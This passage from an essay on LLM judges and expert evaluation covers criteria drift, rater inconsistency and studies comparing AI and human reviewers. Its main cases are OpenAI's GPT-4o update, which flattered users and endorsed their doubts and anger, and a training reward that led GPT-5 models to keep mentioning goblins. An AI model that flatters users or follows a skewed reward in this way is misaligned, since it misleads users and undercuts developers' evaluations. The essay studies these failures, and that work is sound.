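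In another case, a scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric did cover this, in two items, but the judge confidently passed both because the paper compared its method with several others. Those comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

The drop in agreement from 80% to 69% could be chance, because the 95% interval for agreement on quality and impact runs from 54% to 83%. The interval for coverage is also wide, from 73% to 100%. The scientists knew that AI had written the papers and were comparing them with their own work, which may have made them harsher. Each paper had only one expert reader, so nobody can calculate a human ceiling. Because the study starts from the scientists' criticisms, it can't measure how often the judge raised faults that they would have rejected.

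Random variation in the judge probably explains little of the disagreement. In a separate check, GPT-6 Astra rated the rubric items for these follow-ups four times and gave about 90% of them the same rating every time.

### How reading outputs changes the criteria

The scientists knew their subjects well and had a clear goal. Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift in nine practitioners who had a simpler task but less settled criteria. GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks, and they thought aloud as they marked outputs good or bad.

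Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and these five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Another participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

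Only the first kind of drift clearly adds information. People who relax a rule may have realised it was unreasonable, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels can misrepresent what the expert now thinks.

Experts refine their standard as they label, so their early labels can mislead the developer of a judge. Suppose the phone company's expert labels 150 letters and realises only at the 60th that "Good news" is wrong in a letter about a death. Any earlier letters with that fault are still labelled good. If the judge flags them, the developer will see what look like false alarms and may revise the prompt until the judge accepts the fault. The expert can prevent this by regrading the early letters at the end, preferably without seeing the old grades.

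Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because participants adapted theirs to the outputs in front of them and a new model will produce different outputs. But a 40-minute session is too short to test that. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The two ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.59. The second rating was on average 0.44 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10, which could be chance, and the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. The researchers seem to have kept much the same standard but applied it inconsistently.

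Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement in the second round disappeared when they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. This is weak evidence that a tuned judge goes out of date, because that change was not clearly different from zero. Nearly half of the second-round ideas had also appeared in the first round, which left less room for improvement.

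### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-known case in which experts sensed a problem that tests missed is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

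OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it released a model update. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

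None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because people often enjoy flattery at first. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

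After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to plan trials with volunteers before some releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers' judgment, and in hindsight that is clearly right. But the episode is weak evidence that experts sense things nobody can write down, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for that rule, a gap that a new test could fill.

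The testers may even have identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

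OpenAI doesn't say whether LLM judges scored the offline tests. The episode therefore shows only that automated tests can miss a fault in tone. A judge asked directly about flattery might have caught it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI discovered the habit through people's observations rather than a failing test. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch.

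At the time, OpenAI did not find this very alarming. The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and the company traced them to a personality option called "Nerdy". Responses written with that option made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained two-thirds of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. One of the training rewards for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers written without that personality.

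OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. The fault is the repetition across answers, which an expert can notice by reading 50 in a row. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect it, however good its taste. Tests of a judge usually compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts on individual outputs, so they don't measure this advantage that experts have.

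Once somebody had noticed the goblins, a word count could track them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins again as soon as they tested it in OpenAI's coding tool. A test that counted only goblins would have missed the other overused creatures the company found, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

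### How often intuition is right

People remember the GPT-4o testers because they were right. OpenAI had already released five major updates to that model, and it doesn't say in its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine.

Suppose a company tests 50 updates, two of which have a serious hidden fault. Its testers feel that something is off with both of those and with 10 of the other 48. They have caught every fault, but only two of their 12 objections (17%) were correct. If the company always obeyed them, it would hold back five good updates for every bad one. Their objections would still be useful, because an update they object to has a 17% chance of a serious fault, compared with 4% for all updates, and that may well justify another week of testing. A company can find out how reliable its own testers are by recording every objection before release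 and checking later which ones were right.

Experts' stated criticisms are often weak too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a composite of the three, the papers' top-rated human reviewers scored 48.2%, while an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

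The comparison favours the AI reviewers somewhat. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper and required evidence for each, whereas human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms. The result is still a problem for any study that, like *Into the Unknown*, treats one expert's criticisms as the correct answer.

Experts also notice different things from one another. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points in the first one's review, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%, so an AI reviewer that missed three-quarters of an expert's points did about as well as another expert. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, so AI also notices things that experts miss. But adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding people, because AI reviewers' points overlapped more with one another's (21% for pairs of AI reviewers, against 3%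 for pairs of humans).

### Whether the gap closes or moves on

If a noticed failure can become a new criterion, the gap between judges and experts might close one failure at a time, but the judge must first follow the new criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric's criteria for 1,000 health conversations with responses by Gemma and Llama models, leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked the rubrics by hand. Reversed criteria can also clash with a judge's training, as the new definitions of safety did, so an ordinary new criterion may be easier to follow. A developer who adds a criterion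 should still test the judge on examples that fail only the new criterion.

People's standards can also rise as models improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can vote that both answers are bad. They included only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. This happened both because newcomers were harsher from the start and because existing voters became harsher. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

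Across the whole site, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the site kept adding better models. A typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month. People had raised their standards about as fast as the models had improved.

Their comparisons were steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model of a pair about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A judge calibrated to pass/fail labels from 2023 would therefore have become too lenient within a year, while one that chose the better of two answers might have needed little change.

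These voters were members of the public, and the data end more than two years ago, so experts today may behave differently. The votes also can't show whether people had begun to notice more faults or had become less tolerant of the same ones. The developer needs new criteria only if people are noticing new kinds of fault. If people have become less tolerant, the developer needs to move the line between pass and fail.

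Votes on the unchanged models can also be used to measure the shift. For each model, Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become, then subtracted that from the model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. The phone company could do something similar by keeping a fixed set of old letters and having its expert regrade a few each month, mixed in with new ones. If the expert starts to fail letters that used to pass, the expert's reasons would help show whether the rubric needs a new criterion or the judge needs a stricter threshold.
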